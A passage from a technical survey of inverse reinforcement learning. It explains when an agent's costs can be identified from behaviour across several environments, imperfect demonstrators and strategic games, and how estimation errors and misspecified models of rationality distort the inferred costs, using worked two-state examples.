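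Their simulations are therefore more informative about accuracy. In a 10 × 10 maze, one random cell had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had reward 0. The error was the largest mistake in any cell's reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Method | Mazes observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze, with Ng and Russell's rule | 1 | above 5 |
| Random mazes, better of two kinds | 25 | 0.97 |
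| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

An estimate that found the large reward and missed all five small ones would have an error of 1. Estimates from random mazes did hardly better, while 25 greedily chosen mazes were enough to find the small rewards too. Since behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, the comparison relies on their known upper limit of 10.

### Two environments are often enough for random choice

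An entropy-regularised agent reveals much more in each environment, because the observer learns a real-valued frequency for each action rather than just one chosen action per state. If the observer knows λ, any two costs that fit the agent's behaviour in one environment differ by a cost that is trivial in that environment. If both also fit an agent's behaviour in a second environment, their difference must be trivial there too. The two environments together therefore determine the cost up to costs that are trivial in both.

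Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

g(s) − γ·E[g(s')] = h(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[h(s')], for every state s and action a,

holds only when at least one of the functions g and h is constant. The tildes mark the discount factor and transition probabilities of the second environment. Each side is the general form of a trivial cost, so the condition amounts to saying that only constants are trivial in both environments. By their Theorem 2, if two agents with the same cost act in a value-distinguishing pair of environments, their policies determine that cost up to an added constant. The argument above proves it: the difference between two candidates is trivial in both environments and is therefore a constant.

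The environments may differ in their discount factors alone. To see that 0.5 and 0.9 are enough in the two-state example, start from the trivial costs for a general γ:

w = (1 − γ)·u(1), x = u(1) − γ·u(2), y = (1 − γ)·u(2), z = u(2) − γ·u(1).

Eliminating u gives

x = w + (γ/(1 − γ))·(w − y) and z = y − (γ/(1 − γ))·(w − y).

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 1 when γ = 0.5 and 9 when γ = 0.9. If a cost is trivial under both discount factors, then w − y = 9(w − y), so w = y. Then x = w and z = y, so all four costs are equal. The pair of discount factors is therefore value-distinguishing, and the cost is identified up to a constant.

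Suppose two agents both have λ = 1 and the costs w = 2, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, which the observer doesn't know. The agent with γ = 0.5 takes the familiar actions, moving from 1 and staying in 2, with probability 0.82 in each state. The agent with γ = 0.9 does so with probability 0.87. The log odds are 1.5 and 1.9. Eliminating v from the formula for the costs that fit gives one equation for x from each agent:

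x = 2w − y − 3 and x = 10w − 9y − 19.

Subtracting them gives 8(w − y) = 16, so w is 2 more than y. Either equation then gives x = w − 1, and the corresponding equation for z gives z = y + 1. The observer has recovered the costs 2, 1, 0 and 1, up to an additive constant, from two sets of frequencies that each fit infinitely many costs. This works because the patient agent gives more weight to later costs, so comparing the two agents separates them from immediate costs.

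The two environments also need to differ enough. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, the 8 in the last calculation would shrink to about 0.04. An error of 0.01 in the constant terms would then cause an error of about 0.25 in w − y, compared with about 0.001 before. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned this system of equations is.

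### A test for any number of experts

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check as stated, because it concerns all pairs of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with the rank of a matrix. The matrix has a row for every state and action. With n states, its first n columns turn a function u into the corresponding trivial cost in the first environment, and the next n columns do the same for the second. Its rank is

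2n − (the dimension of the space of costs that are trivial in both environments).

Constants are always trivial in both, so the rank is at most 2n − 1. It equals 2n − 1 exactly when no other functions are trivial in both, so the test is necessary as well as sufficient. With three experts, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1. Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter version of the test for estimated transition probabilities, since a small error can change a matrix's rank.

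If only the discount factor differs, their test reduces to the condition under which a single agent identifies a state-only cost: constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for all actions. To see why this is enough, suppose that u under γ and u' under γ' give the same trivial cost. Then

u(s) − u'(s) = E[γ·u(s') − γ'·u'(s')], for every state and action.

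The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so neither does the expectation on the right. By the condition, γ·u − γ'·u' equals a constant k, and u − u' equals k too. Since γ ≠ γ', these two equations imply that u and u' are constant.

The worker who alternates between home and one of two sites fails this test, however patient they are. Observing the worker in an environment where they could stay at home might reveal whether being at home is better than being at work.

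Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the cost if part of the state is *exogenous*, meaning that it evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. For example, an agent that dislikes rain but can't influence the weather behaves just like one that doesn't mind rain. Adding any function of the weather to the cost changes the total cost of every policy in a given environment by the same amount, so observing experts in different climates doesn't help. This is a serious restriction in economics, where exogenous variables such as customer demand and market prices are common.

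Their experiments include cases of both kinds.

| Setting | States | What differs between experts | Cost identified up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transition probabilities | 18 | Transition probabilities | Yes, in all 100 draws |
| Grid with random slips | 100 | Frequency of slips, or only the discount factor | Yes, in both cases |
| Grid with wind | 400 | Distribution of wind directions | No, with any number of experts |
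| Model of a firm's investment | 400 | Size of random changes in productivity | No |

In the investment model, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. By the formula above, 248 dimensions of costs were trivial in both environments, only one of which consisted of constants. Restricting the cost to three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment) removed all the ambiguity. It fixed even the constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

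### Predicting behaviour without identifying the cost

An observer can predict behaviour in a third environment without removing every ambiguity in the cost, provided that every cost that is trivial in both observed environments is also trivial in the third. All costs that fit the data then lead to the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues express this condition as an equality between two ranks and prove that it is also necessary. If it fails, some cost that fits both experts gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

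In the windy grid, a function of wind direction remains unknown, but it doesn't affect behaviour under any wind distribution. After four experts had acted under different distributions, observing more experts added no information, and the recovered cost gave optimal policies for other distributions. In the investment model, the experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the condition held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6.

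Two discount factors in one environment can also be enough to predict behaviour under a third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for the case where one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that taking that action just before or just after any other gives the same distribution over the resulting state. An action that leaves the agent where it is, like *stay* in the two-state example, always meets this condition.

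### Several imperfect agents in one environment

An observer who cannot change the environment may still have access to many agents in it, none of them optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assumes that the observer knows a limit ε on how much worse than optimal each agent is. Each limit constrains the costs, and the observer intersects these constraints as before.

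In the two-state example, an imperfect agent can provide an upper limit on a surcharge, which an optimal agent's policy does not. Suppose an agent stays in state 1 forever, and the observer knows its total cost is at most 1 above the optimum. The agent incurs the surcharge p for staying in state 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2p, so 2p ≤ 1 and p ≤ 0.5. This rules out the agent with x = 1, for which p is 1.5, and allows the one with x = 3, for which p is 0.5.

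The constraints give no information about shaping, and they can't exclude a trivial cost, under which every agent is optimal. The paper handles trivial costs separately, by choosing the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be worse.

Its theorems give two sufficient conditions for the optimal policy to be nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the optimal policy's and the demonstrators' limits are small. The second is that the demonstrators are all poor but varied enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one of their constraints.

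The experiment tests both routes on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one case, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two and so on, up to an optimal demonstrator who knows all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal. The table shows how suboptimal the truly optimal policy is under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. The comparison method, based on maximum entropy, fits a single model of random choice to all the recordings.

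| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows one portal, almost all of them walk past any given shortcut. A method that treats frequent actions as good ones therefore rates walking past it as right, and adding more demonstrators of the same kind doesn't correct this error. The intersection method instead requires that no demonstrator do too badly. A constant reward would score a perfect zero, so a low score is informative here only because the method also requires the demonstrators to do better than the baseline.

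The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to learn a score for answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. A constant score would get 50 per cent, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent.

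All of this depends on the limits ε. When they are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. Constraints tuned this way no longer represent knowledge about the demonstrators.

### Varying the other player's policy

When an agent's costs depend on what another agent does, the other agent's policy is part of its environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with entropy-regularised choices. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward to choose a better policy.

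Imagine a ranger who patrols the north of a park with probability p and otherwise the south. A poacher chooses one of the two areas. Being caught costs the poacher c_N in the north and c_S in the south, there are no other costs, and λ = 1. The log odds that the poacher goes south are

p·c_N − (1 − p)·c_S.

If the ranger keeps p fixed, the poacher's choices give only one equation for two unknowns, however long this continues. If p = 0.5 and the poacher uses both areas equally, the ranger learns that c_N = c_S, but both costs could be 1 or 100. If the ranger then raises p to 0.8 and the log odds become 1.8, then 0.6·c_N = 1.8, so both costs are 3.

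Bergerault and colleagues prove that this limitation can matter for the leader's own decisions. In some games, if the leader observes the follower's response to only one policy, no method can guarantee a loss below a certain positive level with probability greater than one half, whichever policy that is and even with unlimited data. They therefore choose each new leader policy to make the follower's response as informative as possible about its reward, given the current estimate. After a warm-up phase, the leader's loss falls in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of further interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

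The required length of the warm-up grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative to the randomness of its choices, because a follower that almost always makes the same choice gives the leader little information about its alternatives.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on an anti-poaching benchmark with 50 random seeds. They report that it roughly matched or beat random leader policies, whether redrawn at each step or fixed throughout, and methods that observe the play of an expert pair. In another test, the ranger used rewards learned from 1,600 poacher actions to plan patrols for new objectives. These games have no states, so the observer doesn't have to separate the follower's immediate costs from later ones. Extending the method to games that unfold over time remains an open problem.

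### Does the cost stay the same?

Every method that combines environments assumes that they share the same cost. For entropy-regularised agents, this assumption can be partly tested from the data. With n states and k actions, two environments give 2n(k − 1) independent frequencies, while the cost has nk − 1 unknowns up to an additive constant. In a value-distinguishing pair, this leaves n(k − 2) + 1 equations for testing the assumption, or 21 for ten states and four actions. If any of these equations fails, no common cost exists, which is the other possibility Theorem 2 allows.

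The two-state example has only one check, and agents with different costs can easily pass it by accident. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.5 has the costs 2, 1, 0 and 1 as before, but the one with γ = 0.9 has 2, 0, 0 and 2. The common cost w = 2.125, x = 1.25, y = 0 and z = 0.875 still fits both perfectly. Neither agent has this cost, but the observer couldn't tell that from their behaviour.

When agents are assumed to be exactly optimal, the feasible sets always intersect, because each contains the zero cost. A contradiction between observations therefore leaves only trivial costs in the intersection. In that case, an observer should doubt the assumption of optimality before concluding that the agent is indifferent to everything.

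If the cost depends on the next state, changing the environment can also change the average cost c(s,a), even if the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose that moving from state 1 costs 1 when the attempt succeeds and 5 when it fails. In the original environment attempts always succeed, so x = 1. In a new environment where one attempt in four succeeds, the average cost is 4. Trying until an attempt succeeds then costs 6.4 in total, so the agent stays. An observer who assumes that x is the same in both environments will conclude that it was at least 2.5 in the original one.

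The premise is safest when the experimenter changes something the agent does not directly care about, such as the position of a wall. The games also avoid part of the problem, since the follower's reward already depends on the leader's action. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert who adapts as the environment changes over time, and mention finance as a natural application. But a new tax changes what a trade costs as well as what it leads to. The observer could add the tax rate to the state, so that a single cost function covers the periods before and after the change. The costs under the new rate would then be separate unknowns, and the old data would not constrain them without a further assumption about how the tax enters the cost.

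## Small errors and wrong assumptions about the agent

Hadamard's third requirement was stability, meaning that a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. The inverse problem fails this requirement badly when the observer assumes that the agent is exactly optimal. Suppose the agent in the two-state example almost always moves from state 1, but stays there one time in a million. As with any mixed policy, the observer then has to replace the inequality w ≥ (x + y)/2 with the equation w = (x + y)/2, so the feasible set drops from four dimensions to three.

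If the agent also moves from state 2 by mistake, even once in a million times, the other inequality becomes an equation too, and only trivial costs remain. Most people try every available action now and then, so an observer who records them carefully enough and assumes they are exactly optimal will also be left with only trivial costs, such as zero.

The random-choice model from the section on entropy-regularised agents removes the jump because it allows for slips, but its estimates are still very sensitive to how often the agent takes rare actions. With λ = 1, an action that the agent takes once in a thousand times is estimated to be worse than the alternative by 6.9. If the agent takes it once in ten thousand times, the estimate is 9.2, even though the two policies are almost identical. If the observer never sees the action, the estimate is infinite.

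Melo, Lopes and Ferreira analysed policies perturbed in this way and also incomplete policies, where the observer knows the action in only some states. When the policy is incomplete, the set of costs that fit isn't always convex, and then a single linear program can't describe it. Suppose the observer sees the agent move from state 1 but has no record of what it does in state 2. A cost fits if some optimal policy moves from state 1, whatever that policy does in state 2. The costs (w, x, y, z) = (0, 0, 0, 1) fit, since staying in state 1 and leaving it for good both cost nothing. The costs (−1, 0, 0, −3) also fit, since staying in state 1 and moving back and forth both have a total cost of −2. Their average, (−0.5, 0, 0, −1), doesn't fit, because staying then has a total cost of −1 and moving back and forth only −0.67, so the agent should stay.

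### Allowing a tolerance

The obvious repair for slips is to require that the policy be nearly optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues relax both conditions of their theorem by the same amount ε. A cost c is ε-feasible if some function u satisfies

c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')] ≥ −ε for every state and action, and Σ μ(s,a)·(c(s,a) − u(s) + γ·E[u(s')]) ≤ ε.

The second condition says that the observed policy's total cost exceeds the average of u over the starting states by at most ε. The first implies that no policy can have a total below that average by more than ε/(1 − γ), because each step can fall short by at most ε and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). Adding the two gives a gap between the observed policy and the best one of at most

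ε + ε/(1 − γ) = ε·(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

Conversely, if the gap is no larger than this, then u = V* + ε/(1 − γ) satisfies both conditions. So a cost is ε-feasible exactly when the observed policy is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal for that cost.

| Discount factor | Permitted gap in total cost | Permitted gap per discounted step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3ε | 1.5ε |
| 0.9 | 11ε | 1.1ε |
| 0.99 | 101ε | 1.01ε |

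The numbers in the middle column grow mostly because the horizon gets longer. Totals themselves grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and the gap per step never exceeds 2ε.

Suppose an agent in the two-state example has the first agent's costs, starts in state 1, and stays there by mistake one time in a hundred. The surcharge for staying is 1.5 and the expected discounted number of mistakes is about 0.01, so the agent's expected total loss is about 0.015. This is less than the gap of 0.03 permitted when ε = 0.01, so the set again contains the true cost.

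Unfortunately, many other costs are also ε-feasible, because ε is an amount of cost and a policy doesn't determine the scale of costs. Suppose an agent enjoys state 1 and wants to return to it from state 2, with w = 0, x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. Without slips, the observed policy has a total cost of 2 from state 1, while the best possible total is 0. Dividing all four costs by 100 reduces the gap to 0.02, so a cost that implies exactly the opposite preferences becomes ε-feasible. For this reason, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 before it sets any limit on suboptimality.

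Kamoutsi and colleagues' own constraint, that the slacks add up to 1, also fixes a scale, but it excludes the zero cost only if ε is small enough. Suppose there are n states and k actions, c = 0, and u equals −1/(nk(1 − γ)) in every state. Every slack is then 1/(nk), so the slacks add up to 1, and their sum weighted by the policy's visits is 1/(nk(1 − γ)). The zero cost therefore satisfies all the conditions whenever ε is at least 1/(nk(1 − γ)). This threshold is 0.5 in the two-state example, which is a very loose tolerance, but it is 0.01 with 100 states, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

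The tolerance does restore good behaviour in the limit. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove, for costs built from a fixed set of features, that if ε shrinks to zero, every limit of ε-feasible costs fits the policy exactly. Their other guarantee, meant to show that the enlarged set isn't needlessly large, is empty. For every ε-feasible cost, they find an exactly feasible one under which the policy optimal for the first cost does nearly as well as the observed policy. But the zero cost is exactly feasible and makes all policies equally good, so it would serve for any inferred cost at all, and the cost they construct in the proof is itself trivial.

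### Errors in the transition probabilities

The observer may also be wrong about the environment. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), study an observer who knows the policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. Their rewards, written here as costs, depend only on the state.

The observed action's advantage over an unused action in the same state is the expected remaining cost after the unused action minus the expected remaining cost after the observed one. The problem is *β-strictly separable* if some cost function, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, gives the observed action an advantage of at least β over every unused action in every state.

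In the original two-state environment, the best possible β is 1. If an attempt to move from state 1 succeeds only with probability q, the best possible β falls to 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.4 for the deteriorated passage with q = 0.25 and about 0.02 for q = 0.01. The less the agent's choice affects where it goes, the more easily an error in the estimated probabilities can hide the reason for the choice.

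Komanduru and Honorio look for the cost function with the smallest sum of absolute values for which every *estimated* advantage is at least 1. Each advantage is a weighted sum of costs. Let e be the largest error in any of the weights. Under the scaled cost function from the definition, every estimated advantage is at least β − e, so dividing that function by β − e gives a permitted cost function whose absolute values sum to 1/(β − e). The sum for the inferred cost function is therefore at most 1/(β − e), and its true advantages are at least 1 − e/(β − e). This bound is nonnegative when e ≤ β/2, so the observed policy is then optimal for the inferred cost in the true environment.

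If β is zero, no level of accuracy is enough. Under every non-trivial cost that fits, some unused action ties with the observed one, and the slightest error can turn the tie into a violation. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that such problems would take infinitely many samples. Their class of problems in which no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal is empty as they define it, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. For some policies, though, only constants fit, as with "stay in both" under state-only costs.

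Their bound on the number of samples grows with 1/β² and only logarithmically with the numbers of states and actions. It is a worst-case bound and can be very loose. For the deteriorated passage, if the method is allowed a 5 per cent chance of failure and each state is reachable from the start with probability at least one half, the bound is about 166,000 samples. But the only evidence the method requires about the passage is that an attempt can succeed, and eleven attempts have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one success.

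The guarantee is only that the inferred cost belongs to the feasible set, not that it is the true cost. If costs may depend on the action, the separability condition always holds for a policy with one action per state, because the zero-one cost (0 for the policy's action, 1 for any other) satisfies it in any environment. That cost is perfectly robust to errors about the environment because it doesn't depend on the environment.

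### Estimating the set instead of the cost

With more data, we can estimate the feasible set more accurately, but we still can't single out one cost within it. Metelli, Lazzati and their co-authors therefore estimate the whole set.

The general formula for the feasible set shows why this problem can be stable. Suppose the agent takes one known action in each state and only the transition probabilities are uncertain. Every cost that fits is a trivial cost, u(s) − γ·E[u(s')], plus surcharges on the unused actions. If we keep u and the surcharges but compute the expectation with the estimated probabilities, we get a cost in the estimated feasible set. It differs from the original cost only by γ times the error in E[u(s')], which is small if the probabilities are nearly right. The same step works in the other direction, so each cost in either set is close to some cost in the other, provided that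 u is bounded.

If the true probability of success in the deteriorated passage is 0.25 and the observer estimates it as 0.27, the cost of moving changes by 0.5·0.02·|u(1) − u(2)|, which is 0.04 when u(1) = 4 and u(2) = 0. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 470 attempts, and halving that error takes four times as many.

An uncertain policy is harder to deal with. If the observer knows that the agent always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to each state reveals the policy. But if an exactly optimal agent might randomise between tied actions, an action that it takes with probability 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a record of a thousand visits to that state. The observer then writes down an inequality where there should be an equation, and the estimated set has one dimension too many. This is the same discontinuity as before.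 To limit the risk, the observer needs to know in advance a minimum probability for every action the agent uses.

### The best fit in a family that is wrong

For entropy-regularised agents, frequencies change smoothly with costs, and estimation is easier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an error rate of 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, while earlier guarantees fell only as 1/√n. With 10,000 trajectories, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, before constants. The 1/n rate applies once n is large enough, and the required n rises as the agent becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute when transitions are random.

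Their upper bounds don't assume that the model is correct. If no cost in the chosen family reproduces the agent's behaviour, the estimate converges at the same rate to the cost that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's trajectories and the predicted ones. That cost therefore depends on which states the agent visits most.

An earlier agent moved from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.8 and stayed in state 2 with probability 0.9, and no state-only cost fitted both frequencies. If the observer fits one anyway, with λ = 1 and each visit weighted by its discount, the model must predict the same probability of choosing state 2 from both states. The best fit is therefore an average of 0.8 and 0.9, weighted by the discounted visits to each state.

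| Where the agent starts | Fitted probability of choosing state 2 | Fitted value of c(1) − c(2) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.842 | 3.35 |
| State 2 | 0.895 | 4.28 |

The agent's costs and choice probabilities are the same in both rows. Even with unlimited data, two observers would report different costs with great confidence because they watched from different starting points. A fast convergence rate means that the estimate approaches the best fit quickly, but the best fit may not describe the agent.

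### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in the model of an agent's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred cost. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an agent may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred cost is wrong. A departure is harmless if the inferred cost is still equivalent to the true one by the standard the observer's purpose requires.

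Some wrong assumptions about the agent still let an observer rank all policies correctly, which is a fairly strict standard. For example, an observer who assumes λ = 1 for an entropy-regularised agent whose λ is 2 infers half the true cost, up to shaping, and this leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the agent is more erratic in some states than in others, assuming a single λ shrinks the costs in some states more than in others, and the ranking can change.

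A wrong assumption about the discount factor distorts the inferred costs more. Suppose state 1 costs D more per step than state 2, and moving costs an additional 5. An exactly optimal agent moves from state 1 if 5 ≤ D·γ/(1 − γ), which requires D to be at least 0.56 when γ = 0.9 and at least 5 when γ = 0.5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 for an agent with γ = 0.9 will therefore mistake its patience for a strong dislike of state 1.

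In both cases, the agent at least optimises something of the assumed general form. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to the present, and often care about risk. The two-state environment is enough to show what a bias towards the present does. Take w = 1, x = 3 and y = 0, with γ = 0.9, and suppose that the agent multiplies all future costs by an extra factor of one half. In state 1 it compares these plans:

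- Moving now costs 3.
- Moving at the next step costs 1 + 0.5·0.9·3 = 2.35.
- Never moving costs 1 + 0.5·9 = 5.5.

The agent decides to move at the next step. When the next step comes, it makes the same comparison and postpones again. If it never foresees this, it stays in state 1 forever. Its total cost under ordinary discounting is then 10, when leaving would have cost 3.

An observer who knows w and y and assumes the agent is exactly optimal concludes that the cost of moving is at least 10. More recordings only reinforce this mistake, because the agent does the same thing every time. Assuming that the agent makes random slips doesn't help either, because the observer would still mistake a slip that occurs every time for a preference.

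Being wrong about the agent's options has a similar effect. If the way out of state 1 is locked, the agent's staying there is no evidence about the cost of moving. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic for the inference. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is some reason to model the biases of real people in more detail, but Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will ever be free of error, except possibly in very narrow domains.

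### When the agent's rationality is unknown too

An observer could try to infer a model of the agent's errors along with the cost, instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; NeurIPS 2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions.

They describe an agent by a cost function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any cost function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a cost function are compatible with the observed policy if the planner turns that cost function into that policy.

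If planners are unrestricted, every cost function is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the cost is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can also produce the observed behaviour in each of them regardless of the cost.

This kind of ignorance exposes a helper who acts on the agent's behalf to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever policy the helper chooses, its loss under some cost function is at least half of the largest loss possible. This is because a policy's losses under any cost function and its negative add up to the difference between the best total and the worst, so at least one of them is half of that difference or more.

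Results like this usually lose their force once the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. Their argument against relying on it has these premises:

1. The observer knows the whole policy and ranks compatible pairs by simplicity alone.
2. In any reasonable programming language, it takes only a little code to apply a planner to a cost, to negate both, or to turn a policy into a planner or a cost table.
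3. A pair that people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and errors is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The first two premises imply that some absurd pairs of planner and cost are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. One combines the zero cost with a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another combines a planner that minimises only the immediate cost with a cost that is zero when the agent follows the policy and one otherwise. A third negates both parts of the second, so the agent always picks the action with the highest immediate cost under the negated cost. Each can be built from the simplest compatible pair by running that pair's planner on its cost to get the policy, then adding a few lines of code that construct the absurd pair from the policy.

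The same premises imply that for every compatible pair of a cost and a planner, there is another of about the same complexity, with the opposite cost and a planner that acts on the negative of whatever cost it receives. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen and eats may want food and be good at getting it, or may want to go hungry and be very bad at it.

Premise 3 is a conjecture supported by informal evidence. A fair account of a person would have to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers appear to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating people's goals from their mistakes, despite a very long search.

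#### Replies

One reply accepts the proofs but rejects the conjecture. It argues that the complexity of human goals and biases should be compared with the length of the shortest program that produces human behaviour, which is also complex. That program may itself derive the behaviour from the person's actual goals and biases. If so, the absurd pairs would be slightly *longer* than the true one, since the shortest way to write down the policy they contain would be to derive it from the true pair. The true pair also contains information that the policy lacks, but the reply does not count this against it, because every explanation contains more than the thing it explains.

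This reply exposes a gap in the proofs. They show only that the absurd pairs are within a fixed number of bits of the simplest pair, and a few bits can matter. If the observer halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. However, changing the programming language can also shift the comparison by a few bits in either direction. If the observer prefers a cost over its mirror image by only a few bits, that preference may reflect the language more than the agent.

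Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could construct absurd pairs of these too, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because predicting behaviour in familiar conditions doesn't require dividing the agent into planner and cost. The division matters for deciding what would be good for the agent, and no further behaviour tests that directly. People may also have no separate cost function in their heads. The simplest program for their behaviour might then have many parts, and someone would still have to decide which count as goals.

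The agent that keeps postponing its move may be biased towards the present, with x = 3, or perfectly rational, with x = 12. Both explanations fit the same policy, and neither is obviously simpler. A helper who believes the first will get the agent out of state 1, which saves it 7 if it is biased but makes it worse off by 2 if it is rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as approximately rational or which goals are likely. They note that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, and infer that people must already share such assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest. Shah and colleagues proposed starting from a nearly rational planner and letting it adapt to the agent's systematic errors, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach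 ran into significant practical difficulties.

The observer can also measure the agent's bias using tasks with known costs. Suppose an experimenter pays the agent to leave state 1, and the agent postpones leaving even when the payment clearly exceeds the trouble. The observer can use the delay to estimate the bias, then include that bias in a model of how the agent plans and use the model to infer costs in other tasks. This assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes when the experimenter doesn't set the costs.
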